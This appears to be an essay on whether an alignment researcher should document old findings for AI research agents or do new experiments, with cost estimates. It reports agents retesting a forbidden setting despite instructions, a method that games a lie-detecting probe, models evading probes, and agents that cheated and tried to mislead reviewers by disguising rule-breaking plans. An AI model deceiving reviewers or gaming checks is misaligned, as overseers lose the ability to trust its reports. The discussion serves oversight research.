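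A framing that nobody can test today may become testable later. Carlsmith points out that this has already happened with some theoretical ideas about deceptive alignment and supervising capable AI. If the researcher records her framing, agents won't have to pick it out of a thousand objections again when a test becomes possible.

The folder could also help people find out which agents have good judgement. The institute's researchers propose giving agents the notes, code and meeting records of a completed project, then comparing how well agents and people continue it. She could hand over everything up to the week before she changed her question and see whether an agent changes it too. The result would show whether the agent agrees with her, but she would still have to argue that she was right.

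## Writing up old work or doing new work

The researcher can decide separately whether to write up each note in the folder. Two months of full-time writing would cost about $48,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in August, well above the $30,000 assumed earlier, and much of the folder wouldn't justify that expense.

### The price of two notes

Let w be the effort of writing a note, S the effort agents would save by acting on it, and u the chance that the note changes what they search. The note is worth writing if uS is greater than w. The earlier rediscovery formula left out u, which amounts to assuming that agents act on whatever they read.

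One candidate for a note is the failed training method, which lowered the probe's lie score without stopping the lies. Suppose an agent would need ten hours to try the method, run a separate deception benchmark and see no improvement. At April's $22 per agent-hour, that would cost $220. She guesses that the note would take an hour to write and have a 50% chance of preventing the attempt. The note would then cost $150 and save an average of $110 for each team that would otherwise have tried the method.

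She could also write a note explaining why she doubts the usual definition of lying, including the example of the deleted tests and the probe results that changed her mind. She guesses the note would take 40 hours, or $6,000 of her time. Suppose AI companies will spend $900,000 on fifty projects the size of April's $18,000 experiment, all using a definition that misses such cases. Suppose also that she has an even chance of being right, that there is an even chance nobody else would raise the point in time, and that the note would then have a 5% chance of redirecting the work. Its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × $900,000, or $11,250.

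| | Failed training method | Doubt about the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | $150 | $6,000 |
| Expected saving | $110 per team | $11,250 |
| Worth writing? | Not for one team | Yes |
| What reverses the answer | A second team, or a run that costs over $300 | A chance of redirecting the work below 2.7% |

Runs can easily cost more than $300. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two research systems at Amazon, one of which cost about 760 times as much per experiment as the other. If trying the failed method cost 760 times $220, or about $167,000, even a 1% chance of preventing the attempt would justify ten hours of writing. The case for writing up the failure is also stronger if agents don't run a separate benchmark. The method does very well on the probe's own score, so an agent that checked nothing else would report a success, and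 other agents might build on it.

The value of the other note rests almost entirely on guesses, and the note is not worth its cost if the chance that somebody else raises the point in time is above 73%. But the $900,000 covers only misdirected research, not the harm that could follow if a company deployed a model that passes its honesty tests and still hides things.

### Whether agents would act on a note

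A 50% chance of preventing a repeated failure may be optimistic. In one of the Amazon systems, the agents' instructions said that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) causes overfitting and that they should not test it again. Chandran and colleagues report that the agents still tested it at least six times, reasoning that the context was different. The researchers attribute this to limited context windows, the lack of a lasting memory of failures, and the agents' tendency to rationalise.

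It may help to make agents respond to each note. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a separate agent writes a short record of every failed attempt. Before its next experiment, a research agent has to adopt or reject each record and explain why. Wang tested this on three open problems about how a wave interacts with a current. Agents with no records solved none, agents with records of earlier successes solved one, and agents with records of failures solved all three. On a different system of equations, agents with the same failure records solved two of four problems, while agents without them solved none. These are tiny samples from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they suggest that a warning can carry over to a new problem when a successful method doesn't.

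The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that writing for AI has much effect. His Astral Codex Ten post *Writing For The AIs* separates three aims: helping AIs learn what the writer knows, persuading them of the writer's beliefs, and letting them model the writer well enough to simulate that person later. Alexander is glad when a chatbot refers people to one of his posts, but calls this "good work with a time limit". He expects that in a few years AIs will review the evidence and summarise it equally well themselves.

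Alexander is more sceptical about persuasion. He thinks companies will probably use alignment training to settle a model's stance on sensitive subjects such as religion, whatever the model has read. If they didn't, and the model took a weighted average of all its training text, one essay would have almost no effect. If the model instead thought the question through for itself, a superintelligent one would get far beyond anything the essay could add. Writing for AI can therefore persuade it only in some "sweet spot" between these cases, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would produce one. He mostly finds the idea of being simulated creepy.

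His time limit applies to reviews of published evidence. The evidence in the folder is unpublished, so an AI would have to rerun the experiments before it could summarise them. A note in an agent's workspace doesn't have to outweigh millions of other texts, because the agent reads it directly. And the first automated researchers may be in Alexander's sweet spot for a while, since they can follow up an argument they might not have picked out for themselves.

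The objection is stronger against a public post that has to reach agents through their training. Another blogger, Sean Goedecke, agrees that writing to shape the personality of future AIs is pointless, but still wrote a great deal in one year to get ideas into the training data early, hoping that models would pass them on to human readers. The researcher can reach the agents more directly by sending her note to the people who write their prompts.

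### What writing costs now

An agent doesn't need a polished paper to benefit from earlier work. In another of Wang's tests, agents solved 31.6% of scientific programming tasks on the first attempt and no more when they simply tried again. They solved 36.8% when given one record of what had gone wrong, which was about 300 tokens long, or perhaps 200 words.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* has evidence that organising research material well helps a model answer questions about it, but that including failed attempts helps much more. It tested a model on 450 questions about research projects, giving it either a conventional paper and code or the structured package designed for agents. On questions that the conventional paper could answer, the package raised accuracy from 81% to 96%. On questions about failed attempts, which only the package covered, accuracy rose from 16% to 81%.

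Records take the least effort when nobody has to write them. The same team built a tool that picks out decisions, experiments and dead ends from each conversation between a researcher and a coding agent. For a dead end, it stores the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. It also records who had each idea, and counts an AI's suggestion as the researcher's view only after she confirms it. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* proposes collecting much more, including document histories, screen recordings, keystrokes, meetings and spoken commentary, but acknowledges that some of this could be too inconvenient or distracting.

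For finished work, the team's second tool converts papers, code and logs into the same package. It can't restore anything the sources leave out, so the researcher would have to add from memory why she dropped an approach. She would also have to check the result, because an AI reviewer can miss errors. When the team planted errors in converted papers, the reviewer caught all 23 claims that recommended a documented dead end, but only 5 of 23 experiments that referred to a claim that didn't exist.

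Suppose an agent drafts a record of each of her sixty experiments, and she spends ten minutes correcting each draft. That takes ten hours and costs $1,500, or $25 a record. At that price, the note on the failed training method would pay for itself if there were a 23% chance that at least one team would otherwise try the method.

This also weakens some common reasons for not writing. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI professor David Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia tend to give three reasons for not publishing in traditional machine learning venues: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are busy and nobody wants to do it. But agents at other companies don't work with these researchers, a log doesn't have to be a paper, and an agent can do most of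 the drafting.

Polish still matters when a writer has to convince people, such as the leaders who decide what a company's agents work on. The note on the definition of lying is also unlikely to become much quicker to write, because most of its 40 hours would go into working out the argument.

### How a note can do harm

A bad note can be worse than none. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave agents lessons from earlier tasks, such as household chores in a text-based simulation. They examined 355 failures on tasks the agents had solved three times out of three without any lessons. An AI judge traced 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed, most often because the lesson was wrong. In other cases the agent had misused a sound lesson or applied it outside its scope.

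The lessons still did more good than harm. In Lee and colleagues' own system, the average score rose from 79.5 without lessons to 87.0 with them, and to 90.2 when each lesson came with a link to the raw record of the run behind it. The links halved the failures caused by wrong or out-of-scope lessons. These tasks are much simpler than research, but researchers could easily copy the method by keeping their experiment logs and linking every note to them.

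Even a small risk of misleading agents can outweigh the value of a note on a cheap failure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the note on the training method stops agents from trying a variant that would work on a newer model, and that finding an equally good method would cost as much as April's experiment. The expected loss is $180, more than the $110 that the note saves one team. She can reduce the risk by being exact about what failed. Wang's records classify each failure by its kind, its scope and how conclusive it was, and recommend what to do next. Hers might look like this:

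| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What she tried | Training a model to lower the lie score from one fixed probe |
| What happened | The score fell, but the model lied as often on a separate benchmark |
| Who and what | Her own runs, on a small open model from 2025 |
| Kind of failure | The method; she had ruled out a bug in the code |
| Conditions | Three runs, with the probe reading only the last word of each answer |
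| What might change the result | Retraining the probe as the model changes |
| Evidence | Code, training logs and the model's answers |

An agent can use the training logs to check whether the failure means the direction is not worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues give the example of a method that scores badly because its gradients, the signals used to update a model, grow out of control. A program given only the score might abandon the whole direction, but an agent that reads the logs can correct the settings and rerun the method.

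Careful labels won't help if an agent treats the record as a complete list of options, as the one that missed the int8 shortcut may have done. If operators withhold the record from one team in five, they lose about a fifth of what it saves, but those teams still look at the problem afresh.

The same precautions apply to a weak agenda. If the researcher's definition of lying caught on, agents might optimise for it as uncritically as they now do for the usual one. Her note should include the case of the obedient lie, so that readers can see where her definition fails.

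Some notes could also help people build more powerful AI, and publishing an insight does harm if it speeds up that work more than it speeds up alignment. Kim points out that some alignment methods are too inefficient to contribute much to current AI progress, although experiments with them still teach something. Most of her failed experiments probably belong in this group. Her notes on how models evade a probe are riskier, because they could end up in the training data of the models she wants to probe. She could share those privately with a few safety teams, though fewer agents would then benefit.

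### What can't wait

Rediscovering an insight late is worth much less if people need it to oversee the first automated researchers. Agents that do alignment research already try to deceive their supervisors occasionally. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed in August. Most of the cheating was rerunning a method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a plan that broke the rules. None of those eight attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard.

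Suppose a company's agents write 100 research reports a week, and it takes ten weeks for anyone to notice that the company's honesty tests miss statements that are true but leave out something important. Rediscovering this may have cost only $5,000, but somebody now has to recheck 1,000 reports. At an hour each, that costs $150,000, and other agents have already been building on those reports.

Benchmarks may not reveal such a problem in time. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to need one, so agents have nothing to optimise. Others may appear only after days of autonomous work, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. The researcher should therefore start by writing up whatever would help someone supervise agents next month, such as the labelling bug, the ways models evade her probe and her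 doubt about the definition.

Other work takes less effort if she waits. Fowler, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, sees value in delaying tasks that AI will soon take over and moving people to creative, high-level research. In the replies to Nesov's post, Jurkovic similarly suggests putting off projects that need a lot of engineering. She can put off turning her records into a readable paper, but she can't delay recording why she stopped an experiment, because she is the only source and will gradually forget.

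### The case for new experiments

People who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they "can't be standing around writing", as Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told Transformer. A better argument for new work is that it trains researchers' judgement. If agents soon run most experiments, researchers will mainly contribute by choosing directions and noticing when results don't make sense. Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for people to implement ideas and invest heavily in researchers with good taste.

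The blog Strata of the World argues that research taste comes from seeing many ideas succeed or fail, and that the best feedback comes from running your own experiments because "reality does not lie". Kim adds that practical work can produce unexpected insights into how to evaluate alignment. This experience may be especially valuable for a limited time. Jurkovic expects a period when agents are very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and AI companies are eager to hire experts to supervise them. Wentworth advised researchers to build the skills they will need to use AI researchers themselves.

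Suppose she will soon direct $1 million of agents' work a year, and two months of new experiments would improve her choices enough to make that work 5% more valuable. The gain would be $50,000 a year, in addition to the value of anything she discovers. If she runs the experiments with a coding agent, a tool can also record them as she goes. A full write-up of the folder would probably be worth less. The write-up could also improve other people's judgement, but they would probably learn less from reading about a failure than from having one themselves.

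On these guesses, she should spend about 50 hours on the folder, ten correcting the drafted records and 40 on the definition of lying. That leaves nearly seven of the eight weeks for new experiments. Before committing the 40 hours, she could write a one-page version in four hours for $600, which would pay for itself even with only a 0.27% chance of redirecting the work. She could then give the page to ten agents, withhold it from ten others, and have each spend an hour proposing honesty tests, for about $440 in total. If the two groups propose the same tests, she would have good reason to spend the remaining hours on experiments instead. The comparison wouldn't show whether companies will pass the page on to their agents.
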